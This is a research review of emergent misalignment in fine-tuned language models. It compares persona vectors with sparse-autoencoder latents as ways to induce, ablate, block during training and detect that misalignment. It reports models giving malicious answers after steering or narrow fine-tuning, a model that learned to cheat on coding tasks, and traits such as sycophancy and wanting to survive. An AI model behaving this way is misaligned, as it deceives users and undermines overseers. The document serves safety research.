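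The steering strength a persona vector needs is a rough clue to whether the small component it shares with a latent is enough to explain its effect. Suppose that only the component along the latent's direction makes answers malicious, and that the latent works at a strength of 0.4 times the typical activation length, the value OpenAI used for its first round of steering. A persona vector with a cosine of 0.35 to the latent would need a strength of 1.1 to add the same amount along that direction. With a cosine of 0.17, it would need 2.4, more than twice the length of the activation itself, which would probably make the text incoherent. If such a vector worked at an ordinary strength, the rest of the vector would have to contribute too, perhaps by weakening the assistant persona or strengthening other malicious latents.

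## Adding and removing the directions in a running model

Nadaf's work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is the most detailed test of a prompt-derived direction for emergent misalignment. Nadaf extracted the direction from the released chat model, before any fine-tuning on bad data, then added it to that same model and removed it from a misaligned one. Extracting it before the fine-tuning matters because a direction taken from an already misaligned model could be something the fine-tuning created.

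### Reading one answer behind two system prompts

In Chen and colleagues' method, the model writes different answers under opposed system prompts, so the persona vector can pick up differences in wording and tone. Nadaf uses the same answer with both prompts, so the difference in activations comes from the prompts. The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that question and answer twice, once with a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one that describes the writer as carefully cautious. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each pass and subtracts one average from the other.

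The model never has to write a reckless answer, so refusals can't interfere the way they did when Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b. But the difference shows only how the model represents a description of the writer, and a model could represent a reckless writer without behaving like one. The two system prompts also differ in wording and length, and traces of these differences may remain in the activations.

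Nadaf repeated the extraction with 12 pairs of system prompts in each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code. For each subject, a singular value decomposition found the four directions that account for most of the differences. Together these directions span a subspace, the set of all sums of their multiples.

The persona subspaces for the four subjects overlap strongly. About 82% of what they share lies outside the subspace for writing style, and about 90% lies outside a similar subspace for topic. Nadaf had set a minimum of 70% for both figures before the comparison.

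### Adding the direction to an untouched model

For steering, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 and added only its leading direction. At a dose of 0.30, the vector added at each layer is 30% as long as a typical activation there. The control was a random vector of the same length.

| Dose | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Coherent answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random vector |
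|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |

Each row is based on 700 answers to 83 questions, scored with the thresholds of Betley and colleagues. The misalignment rates are averages over questions and exclude answers about the subject of the bad training data. Including those answers and weighting every answer equally raises the 45.4% to 58.3%. Models that Nadaf fine-tuned on bad advice had a misalignment rate of 27.7% under the table's rule, so steering at the highest dose had a larger effect than fine-tuning.

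The random vector is a weaker control than it looks, because the model is evidently much more sensitive to the persona direction than to a random vector of the same length. At a dose of 0.50, steering with the persona direction left only 4.7% of answers coherent, compared with 87% for the random vector. But general disturbance probably doesn't explain the malice. Even at 0.50, where the random vector had begun to damage the text, it made only 1.6% of answers misaligned. The style direction would have been a better control, since the model uses that direction too, but Nadaf didn't try steering with it.

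The persona direction may also weaken the model's usual assistant manner. The extracted subspace has a mean cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction that Lu and colleagues described. Nadaf removed this overlap in one of the training experiments but not in the steering experiment. The overlap is unlikely to account for all of the 45%, because many of the assistant-like latents that OpenAI found in GPT-4o caused very little misalignment when subtracted.

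Elsewhere in the paper, Nadaf reports that injection destroys coherence near a dose of 0.1, before misalignment appears. This is hard to reconcile with the table unless the two tests injected the direction differently, so the exact doses are less certain.

### Removing it from a misaligned model

Nadaf then ablated the subspace in an already misaligned model as it answered, using all four directions at each of the three layers. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a 36% reduction (95% interval 17% to 52%). Ablating a random four-dimensional subspace left it at 28.2%.

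This control is also imperfect, because ablating the persona subspace removes more of the activation than ablating a random one, whatever the removed part represents. A random subspace of four dimensions out of 5,120 contains less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona subspace contains much more.

Nearly two-thirds of the misalignment remained. Nadaf suggests that the fine-tuned model may have other ways to produce it, or that ablation during answering may be too weak. Nadaf removed the subspace at only three of 48 layers, and later layers could have restored some of it. When Nadaf instead ablated the subspace throughout fine-tuning, misalignment never appeared.

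Ablating a direction at more layers seems to reduce misalignment further. Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues reduced misalignment from 17% to 0.25% by removing a single mean-difference direction at every layer, but only to 4% by removing it at one layer. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

Even at one layer, Soligo and colleagues got a 76% reduction, about twice what Nadaf achieved at three layers. They took their direction from a misaligned model, so it may include changes from fine-tuning that a contrast between system prompts in the original model can't capture. But the two experiments used different models and questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that the prompt-derived subspace is incomplete.

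### Directions taken from misaligned answers

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested behaviour-derived directions in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. To get these directions, they subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones, using 38 to 177 misaligned answers for each training dataset.

Adding a direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining made 2.83% of answers misaligned on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The average covers three repetitions, with directions from separately trained models, and both percentages are of all answers, including incoherent ones. A fourth trained model gave too few misaligned answers to provide a direction.

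In a larger run of 2,000 answers, the model gave misaligned answers 3.55% of the time when steered with the transplanted direction, 0.90% with a random direction, and 0.55% without steering. Drake and Eberstadt also steered with a direction for sentiment, which produced 0.38%. Nadaf's steering experiment lacks this kind of control, which uses a direction for something the model represents. The sentiment result shows that steering along just any meaningful direction isn't enough to make the model malicious.

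The effect is small, but so was the effect of fine-tuning in the same project, where low-rank training on insecure code made only 3.4% of the chat model's answers misaligned. Steering can produce much more misalignment in other settings. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a vector built from a narrow task that led to harmful answers more coherent and easier to act on than those from fine-tuning, though the severity varied considerably between models.

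Drake and Eberstadt had to use a second model because steering the base model mainly made its text incoherent. The base model's activations still contained the direction. So when steering fails, the model may represent the direction but be unable to express it in coherent answers.

The ablation experiments used a chat model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own behaviour-derived direction from the most effective group of layers reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the behaviour-derived direction from all layers reduced misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

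Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not remove their medical model's misalignment. This conflicts with Soligo and colleagues' result, where the direction worked in models trained on other data. Soligo and colleagues' models were all low-rank fine-tunes of a single chat model. Drake and Eberstadt took their code direction from a low-rank fine-tune, but their medical model was fully fine-tuned, so either the data or the training method could explain the difference.

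The geometry also suggests that these directions are less alike than they look. Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. The directions from financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it. The highest cosine that remained for any pair was 0.27, between code and medical advice, while directions from separate training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Ordinary cosines, such as the values above 0.8 that Soligo and colleagues found, may therefore overstate how much of the direction is specific to misalignment.

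### Latents and mean differences on ordinary concepts

None of these experiments steers the same model with both a dictionary latent and a mean difference. General benchmarks do, but for concepts other than malice. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. The concepts came from the labels of latents in Google DeepMind's dictionaries. The researchers computed each mean difference from 72 texts that contained the concept and 72 that didn't.

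A judge gave each steered answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any of the three is low. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0.

Latents did worse than mean differences at both steering and detecting concepts, and prompting steered the model better than either. Their poor results are surprising because the concepts came from the latents' own labels. But a label describes the text on which a latent is active, and a latent can be active on text about baseball while doing little to make the model write about baseball.

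Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor selection of latents caused much of this gap. They compared the activity of Gemma latents with the topic tags that users had added to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped latents that scored poorly on a measure of influence over the model's output, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all of them. With these changes, the latents steered almost as well as low-rank fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting.

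Results from only the best matches show that some latents steer well, but not that a dictionary has a good latent for whatever concept a researcher names. This limitation matters less for emergent misalignment, because OpenAI's researchers didn't need a latent for a particular concept and chose latents by their steering effects.

A dictionary can also improve a mean-difference steering vector. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made steering vectors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from only 50 pairs of examples per trait. It then found the latents that were more active on the examples with the trait, and used a language model to classify them as relevant or irrelevant from their labels. It subtracted the irrelevant latents from the vector and added relevant ones that the examples had missed. The table gives the share of 50 test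 questions on which the model showed each trait.

| Trait | No steering | Latents only | Mean difference | Refined mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 4% | 20% | 34% |
| Accepting correction | 88% | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 24% | 26% | 34% | 44% |
| Wanting to survive | 72% | 74% | 78% | 88% |

The refined vector did best on all five traits, and the plain mean difference did at least as well as steering with latents alone. The individual gaps are uncertain, because each answer counts for two percentage points and the researchers tuned several settings of their own method for each trait.

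The language model classified more than 93.6% of the latents in the original vectors as irrelevant to the trait. This percentage counts every latent equally, though many of the irrelevant ones may contribute very little to the vector's length. Persona vectors made from up to 1,000 answers per side should contain much less random noise, but a dictionary could still help researchers find consistent differences in style.

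### The missing cross-ablation test

Prompt-derived directions and dictionary latents have both passed versions of the causal test, but in different models. Adding Nadaf's direction produced misalignment and removing the direction reduced it, in both cases more than a random control did. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards and away from misalignment with latent #10, though they subtracted a fixed amount instead of ablating the latent. The two kinds of direction also overlap more than chance would produce, which is a weaker test, with a cosine of up to 0.35 between the "evil" persona vector and a crosscoder latent in Llama.

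No published experiment appears to have applied the strongest test, which is whether removing one direction disables the other. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for it, because it has a public dictionary and a latent for harmful jailbreak personas that can make most of its answers misaligned. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Extract an "evil" persona vector from the chat model at the layer where the dictionary was trained.
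2. For each direction, find the steering strength that makes, say, 40% of answers misaligned while keeping incoherence below 10%.
3. Steer with the persona vector at that strength while ablating the latent's decoder vector.
4. Steer with the latent while ablating the persona vector.

If misalignment disappears in both cases, the two directions cause it through a shared component. If it persists in both, they cause it in different ways.

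Ablating the latent's direction would remove some of the misalignment even if the latent had no special role. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.35, ablation reduces the persona vector's component along its original direction by 0.35², or about 12%. On Nadaf's dose curve, a 12% reduction from a dose of 0.30 would cut misalignment from 45% to roughly 27%. The right control is therefore a set of random directions with a cosine of 0.35 to the persona vector. Ordinary random directions would remove almost none of the persona vector, which would make the latent look more important than it is.

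The ablation should also continue through the later layers. Steering with the persona vector at one layer might cause later layers to write the latent's direction back into the residual stream, in which case ablating only at the steered layer would not remove the effect.

Ablating one latent may be too narrow a test, because a persona vector usually overlaps with several. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that when training suppresses a chosen set of latents, misalignment can return through other directions in the same layer. A fuller test would ablate the ten latents closest to the persona vector all at once, and compare the result with that of ablating random subspaces that overlap with the vector equally.

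A related test is to ablate each direction alone, then both together, in a misaligned fine-tuned model. Suppose the model gives misaligned answers 35% of the time, and ablating either direction alone reduces this to 15%. If ablating both also gives 15%, the two ablations probably remove the same cause. If ablating both gives 2%, each removes something that the other leaves behind.

Nadaf came close to running half of the cross-ablation test. A single steering direction caused the misalignment in one of Nadaf's models. When Nadaf ablated the prompt-derived subspace, none of that model's 2,800 answers were misaligned. If the model was strongly misaligned beforehand, the steering direction must have worked almost entirely through that subspace. But Nadaf's full list of experiments includes neither a misalignment rate for this model without ablation nor a random control, so it isn't clear how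 much misalignment there was to remove. The steering direction also wasn't a dictionary latent.

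## Blocking the directions during fine-tuning

Ablating a direction in a misaligned model tests whether the finished model uses it. Blocking the direction throughout fine-tuning, then testing the model with the block removed, shows whether misalignment can develop without it. The two tests can give different results. Fine-tuning might make a model malicious only if the direction is available, even if the finished model then has other ways to produce malicious answers. Or a model might normally use the direction but easily learn to produce malicious answers without it when it is blocked.

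### How projection and steering affect training

Suppose an activation in the original model extends 1 unit along the persona direction, and the model fits the bad training data best when the activation extends 5 units. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add the missing 4 units. The table shows three ways to interfere with this change, each used only during training.

| Intervention during training | Value before the weights change | What the weights learn to add | Value after training, without the intervention |
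|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Projecting the direction out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steering towards it by 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Steering away from it by 4 | −3 | 8 | 9 |

Projection ablates the direction at every step of training. It removes whatever the weights add along the direction, so adding more can't improve the fit to the data. Steering towards the direction supplies the 4 units, so the weights don't need to add them. Chen and colleagues proposed this use of persona vectors and call it preventative steering. Steering away from the direction to discourage the trait increases the amount the weights have to add.

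The table assumes that training closes the whole gap and has no other way to fit the data, but either assumption could be false for a real model.

### Projecting the persona subspace out

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting out the same persona subspace as in the running model, at the same three layers. The misalignment rates below were measured with the projection switched off and averaged over 83 questions.

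| Training data | What Nadaf projected out | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | Nothing | 27.7% |
| Financial advice | Random subspace | 27.5% |
| Financial advice | Persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Financial advice | Persona subspace without its overlap with the assistant direction | 0.0% |
| Financial advice, two passes | Nothing | 25.3% |
| Financial advice, two passes | Persona subspace | 0.02% |
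| Extreme sports advice | Nothing | 25.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | Persona subspace | 0.0% |

The first three rows each combine three training runs. The fourth shows that the subspace's overlap with the assistant direction doesn't explain the result.

This effect is much larger than the 36% reduction from ablating the subspace in an already misaligned model. The random control has the same weakness as in that experiment, and Nadaf used the same random subspace in all three runs.

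The projection also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Before the experiment, Nadaf had set a limit of 5 percentage points on how much the rate of bad financial advice could fall. It fell from 90.2% to 0.0%. This result isn't independent of the fall in the misalignment rate, because the same judge's alignment score determines both rates, and anything that makes all answers more aligned lowers both. But it means the fine-tuning had little visible effect on the model, and a model that hasn't learned to give bad advice is unlikely to become malicious from that training.

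Nadaf suggests that giving reckless financial advice may itself be part of the reckless character, in which case no projection could remove one and keep the other. The projection might also have damaged the model's ability to play any bad character, which Nadaf didn't test. Or the model may have learned to give bad advice in a way that worked only while the projection was on. Switching the projection off restored the usual persona component, which might have overridden what the model had learned. Measuring the advice with the projection left on would help check this.

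Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar experiment in which the model kept more of what it had learned. They trained low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while projecting out a single behaviour-derived direction in the later layers. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, whereas projecting out a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. The two models learned the task about equally well: 8.0% of the coherent code was insecure with the behaviour-derived direction projected out, and 10.4% with the random one.

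Both figures are much lower than the roughly 28% that Drake and Eberstadt report for training without projection, so projecting out even a random direction may interfere with learning. They also trained only one model per condition. Even so, their random-direction control makes it less likely that blocking the direction works only by preventing the model from learning the task.

### Blocking the weight updates instead

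Nadaf also projected the persona subspace out of the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. This prevents training from changing the weights to write directly along those directions, but the activations can still move along them. The projection had no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it. The model also learned to give bad advice at about the same rate in both cases.

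One explanation is that the weights learn to write other directions, which later layers convert into a shift along the persona subspace. When Nadaf instead kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, misalignment still reached 11.5%, so changes made directly within the subspace can also produce some of it. The activation and gradient experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because Nadaf trained adapters on seven kinds of weight matrix in the first but only two in the second.

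A direction in the activations that reveals or controls a persona may therefore be a poor guide to which weight changes produce that persona. The same would apply to a latent's decoder vector, since it also describes activations.

### Steering towards the trait

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering with an "evil" persona vector on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The steering was very effective at preventing broad misalignment and kept the answers coherent, but it also made the models worse at learning the narrow bad behaviour, as Nadaf's projection did. With reinforcement learning, it could prevent a model from learning the task at all, possibly because the model then learns from its own answers, which steering changes.

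Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil in the system prompt during training, works on the same principle without a vector. Kaczér and colleagues found that it prevented broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model but was less effective in a 7-billion-parameter one. Like the vector, it interfered with learning the narrow behaviour.

Preventative steering can also interfere with learning useful things. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 93% of questions about these facts correctly, but it also hallucinated more. They compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training reduced accuracy to 37%, while adding it during training reduced accuracy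 only to 79%.

Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering to ordinary medical data, which doesn't encourage bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to almost zero. If the steering only made it unnecessary for the weights to add a trait, it should have had no effect here. In the toy example, a similar drop happens when the data fits best at 1 unit and the researcher adds 4. The weights learn to subtract the 4, so the value ends at −3 once the steering stops.

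Adding a persona vector during fine-tuning can also change behavior well beyond the named trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen models on data that encouraged hallucination while adding the hallucination vector at one layer. At the highest strength, the models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases, but their compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 61–91% to 4–22%. Most of this fall occurred at strengths where the models still hallucinated in more than 96% of cases.

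So the hallucination vector affected refusals more than it affected hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering mostly counteracted damage that fine-tuning had done to the models' refusals. They didn't test an evil vector, and they ran each condition only once. But the result is a good reason not to assume that blocking a persona vector affects only the trait it is named after.

### Steering away from the trait

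Drake and Eberstadt tested the opposite intervention by fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting a behaviour-derived direction from its activations. Misalignment averaged 49.7% over three training runs, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training, and the increase was 23 to 27 percentage points in every run. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave 15.5 to 19.4%, below ordinary training. They report a weaker subtraction for only one run, in which misalignment was 24.0% after ordinary training, 37.8% with the weaker subtraction and 51.2% at full strength.

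The toy example predicts this, because subtracting the direction gives the weights a larger gap to close, and they overshoot once the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt give nearly the same explanation and describe their result as the mirror image of preventative steering.

The result is therefore evidence that the direction matters in training, even though subtracting it made the model worse, because a direction with no role in learning the bad advice should have behaved like the random ones. In a separate experiment, steering towards the direction while training on insecure code didn't produce broad misalignment, so activating a persona during training isn't enough to make the finished model adopt it. Drake and Eberstadt caution that they ran these tests at 7 billion parameters, where training on insecure code has little broad effect anyway.

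### Concept ablation with dictionary latents and principal components

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025, before Nadaf's experiment. Like that experiment, it projects directions out of the activations during training and tests the model without the projection, but it finds the directions differently. Researchers first let a model become misaligned and compare it with the original to get candidate directions. A person interprets these and picks which to remove. The researchers then fine-tune the original model again with the chosen directions projected out.

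The candidate directions can be latents from a sparse autoencoder or principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Principal components take less compute to find because they don't require a trained dictionary, and researchers can use this method to compare the two sources.

Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with principal components, and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. Nadaf reports that the reduction varied severalfold between models and between the two sources of directions. The result with principal components shows that a large reduction doesn't require a dictionary, but neither account gives a separate figure for the dictionary latents, so we can't tell which source works better.

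Developers do seem to need to interpret the candidate directions before blocking them. Nadaf reports that removing the leading principal components without interpreting them eliminated misalignment but also left the model unable to learn the intended task. A large change during fine-tuning can come from the task itself, just as the latents that rise most aren't always the ones that cause misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues found that adding 100 harmless answers to the training data worked about as well as blocking, so blocking is mainly useful when developers can't change the data.

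GRASP, a later method, also projects directions out of the gradient, which had no effect in Nadaf's experiments. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that GRASP eliminated misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter coding model while preserving 98% of its performance on the insecure-code task. It did better than both versions of concept ablation on both measures. Blocking directions in the gradient can therefore work, and Nadaf's negative result may apply only to the persona subspace or training setup used there.

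### Penalising latents instead of removing them

The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu put on 20 latents at layer 20 of Llama is a softer way to block them. It depends on how each latent's strength compares with its strength in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

*λ* × max(0, *a* − *a*₀)²,

where *a* is its current strength, *a*₀ is its strength in the original model and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If *a*₀ is 3 and *a* is 5, the penalty is 4*λ*, but if *a* is 2, there is no penalty. For latents that fall with misalignment, the two strengths swap places.

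After ordinary training on bad financial advice, 40% of answers were misaligned on 29 questions that Ustaomeroglu and Qu hadn't used to choose the latents. The penalty reduced this to 21% at a moderate strength and 2.8% at a very high one, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the very high strength. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any added incoherence.

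Penalizing the same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while the models gave the intended bad advice only about 4% less often. Unlike Nadaf's projection, it prevented most of the broad misalignment without removing the narrow behaviour. This may be because the penalty only keeps the latents near their original levels, whereas projection removes the persona component altogether. The experiments also used different models and directions, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

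Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their penalty with preventative steering, and found that the penalty prevented more misalignment for the same loss of narrow behaviour. This is the closest to a direct comparison of dictionary latents with a persona vector during training. But penalizing 20 latents differs from adding one vector in both the number of directions and the kind of intervention. A fairer comparison would apply the same penalty to the persona vector.

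Misalignment gradually returned over several passes through the training data, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers, so its return wasn't simply due to those layers learning to bypass the block. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token, the misalignment disappeared, so its source was at or before that layer.

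Repeating the latent search on this model revealed new latents that could steer misalignment. Penalising these as well as the original 20 kept misalignment lower, as expected if training had switched to directions outside the original set.

Persona vectors have a similar problem. Nadaf reports that when Chen and colleagues penalised changes along a trait's direction during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's projection still worked after two passes through the data, but the same thing could happen with longer training.

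### What the disagreements imply about causes

Nadaf argues that projection and steering away have opposite effects because they are different operations. As evidence, Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt's ablation result for bad medical advice, describing it as projection during training. But Drake and Eberstadt did the ablation after training, so their result doesn't show what effect projection during training would have had.

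Drake and Eberstadt emphasise the training data instead. They think that when the harm is hidden, as in insecure code, the persona is a shortcut to fitting the data, so blocking it forces the model to learn the narrow task directly. When the harm is obvious, as in bad medical advice, the persona is in their view part of a more distributed solution, and removing it can backfire. But the financial advice in Nadaf's experiment was also obviously harmful, and projection still prevented misalignment.

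So the type of data can't fully explain the difference. The experiments also differed in model size and in whether the researchers trained adapters or all the weights. To test whether the operation alone explains the difference, researchers could project the direction out while fully fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice.

A direction that causes misalignment may not be necessary for it. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on insecure code taught the model to write insecure code but made only 0.3% of its answers misaligned, compared with 3.4% for low-rank training. Full fine-tuning also moved activations slightly away from the persona direction. A model can therefore learn the narrow task without adopting the persona. It can also become broadly misaligned even when training discourages the latents that normally contribute, as happened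 in the latent-penalty experiment.

Both kinds of direction are best understood as routes by which fine-tuning often produces misalignment. To test whether they are the same route, researchers could project out the persona vector during training and check whether the misalignment latents still become more active. They could then penalise the latents and check whether activations still move along the persona vector. None of these studies reports both measurements.

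## Detecting misalignment early and tracing it to training data

A direction can help detect misalignment even if it is only one of several routes to misalignment. Activations along the direction only need to rise when a model becomes misaligned and stay low otherwise. Such a signal would be valuable because sampling a model's answers can miss misbehaviour that is very rare or that nobody thought to test for. Developers would also like to find harmful training data before they train on it.

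### Latent #10 as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues used latent #10 as a detector by averaging its activation over their 44 evaluation prompts before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o. The average rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, across all the subjects they examined. For the strongest latents, a single prompt was enough to classify the models accurately, though prompts chosen to bring out misalignment worked better than ordinary instructions.

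This perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers picked latent #10 from a ranking based on nine of these misaligned models, and they used the same prompts for the ranking and the test. Tests on models not used to choose the latent are more informative.

One of these tests used mixtures of good and bad examples in different proportions, always 6,000 in total. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. Latent #10 was already substantially more active when only 5% of the examples (300) were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. The sarcasm latents were less useful for detecting misalignment early.

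One explanation is that the model had begun to change in a way too slight to show in its answers. The score counts only clearly malicious answers, so a model could become somewhat more malicious while its score stayed at zero. But latent #10 might also become more active after any training on bad answers, whether or not the model later becomes malicious.

The latent gave an earlier warning than a test for general malice, but a simple behavioural test for insecure code might have given one just as early. On a broader set of tests, the model's tendency to write insecure code was the first measure to exceed its baseline as the share of insecure code grew.

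Latent #10 also became more active in the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. The latent was more active there than in a control model trained on honest solutions, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models. The cheating model did misbehave on other tests, so the warning was justified, but the latent's activation did not show which misbehaviour to look for.

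The models trained on human-written data showed the opposite pattern. They gave some bad answers, but latent #10 showed little activity. One model suggested urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. When the researchers kept only training checkpoints with low incoherence, misalignment fell below 1% for every human-written dataset. That fits their view that the misalignment in these models is a separate effect, but a developer who monitored only latent #10 would have missed these answers.

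We know less about false alarms. Fine-tuning on good medical advice also raised many of Arditi and Chen's misalignment latents, so a detector needs a threshold based on harmless fine-tuning, and that threshold might differ between subject areas.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their search would have worked without prompts designed to bring out misalignment. They re-ranked the latents by how much each one's activation rose on 100 examples from each model's training data. Latent #10 ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the labels of the top 100 might well have noticed them. But two of the ten strongest latents were outside the top 1,000, and researchers can't use steering to confirm which latents matter until they have a behaviour to measure.

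### Whether internal signals follow misalignment through training

In July 2026, Rao and colleagues reported "limited evidence for stable internal signatures" of emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and looked for a sudden change in the weights of the low-rank adapter. In 2025, Turner and colleagues had reported such a change around the point where misalignment appears.

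To find sudden turns during training, Rao and colleagues compared the weights at each step with those five steps earlier and five steps later. If the weights are moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. If the weights turn back on themselves, the cosine is +1. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first round, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later rounds, it had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradients was no more reliable as a sign of misalignment.

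This is a good reason to distrust sudden changes in adapter weights as a warning sign, at least in this model. It is not much evidence against persona vectors or latents, which describe activations, because weights and activations can behave very differently. For example, Nadaf's projection worked on the activations but not on the gradient.

In GPT-4o, the activation of latent #10 rose and fell with misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. Misalignment fell to 0.5% within 35 training steps. The latent's activation also fell, but not to its original level. The model may have kept some tendency towards malice that no longer showed in its answers, or the activation may just take longer to return to normal. Rao and colleagues' repeated cycles would be a good way to test whether models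 with higher remaining activation become misaligned again more easily.

### Predicting harmful data from the loss under steering

Developers can also test the data before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 reduces the training loss on bad advice and usually raises it on good advice. Suppose the model normally gives the next word in a training answer a probability of 20%, and gives it 25% when steered. The loss on that word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it falls from 1.61 to 1.39. If the loss falls over a whole dataset, the more toxic steered model predicts the data better, which suggests that training on it will strengthen the latent.

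The researchers used the AUPRC to measure how well this change in loss separates bad advice from good. The AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged items that are bad, averaged over all possible thresholds, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 prompts. Random guessing would score the share of bad items, about 0.67 if the test included both the obviously wrong and subtly wrong versions of each dataset. The method is therefore informative about whole datasets but makes many mistakes on single examples.

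### Projecting training data onto a persona vector

Chen and colleagues proposed a similar use of persona vectors. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give their formula, called the projection difference, as

score = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *v* is the persona vector, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the answer in the training data, *y*′ is the answer the model would give by itself, and *a* is the activation for that prompt and answer. If the training answer extends 5 units along an "evil" vector and the model's own answer extends 1 unit, the score is 4. A high average over a dataset predicts that training will make the model more evil. The subtraction is there because training on answers the model would have given anyway changes little.

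Kowal and colleagues show that this score is a simplified influence function. An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if training gave slightly more weight to one example. They measure the behaviour as the activation along a persona vector and call the result Concept Influence. To simplify this to the projection difference, they ignore the curvature of the loss and how learning from one prompt affects activations on another, and they replace the gradient of the loss with the difference between the two activations.

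The most serious simplification is probably ignoring how learning carries over between prompts, because emergent misalignment is bad habits carrying over to unrelated prompts. The score measures how strongly the model already represents the training answers as evil, so it cannot detect that training on an innocent-looking answer might make the model act evil on other prompts.

The experiments fit this interpretation. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school maths problems. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained the models. In Qwen, the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, where the harm is visible in the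 text. It was less reliable on the maths problems, where a version that takes less compute because it leaves out the model's own answer sometimes failed completely. Concept Influence, which keeps the gradients, was the best method for the evil trait on all four datasets.

The main advantage of projection is speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 seconds with the faster version, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The Concept Influence time doesn't include estimating the curvature, which takes a lot of computation and memory in large models.

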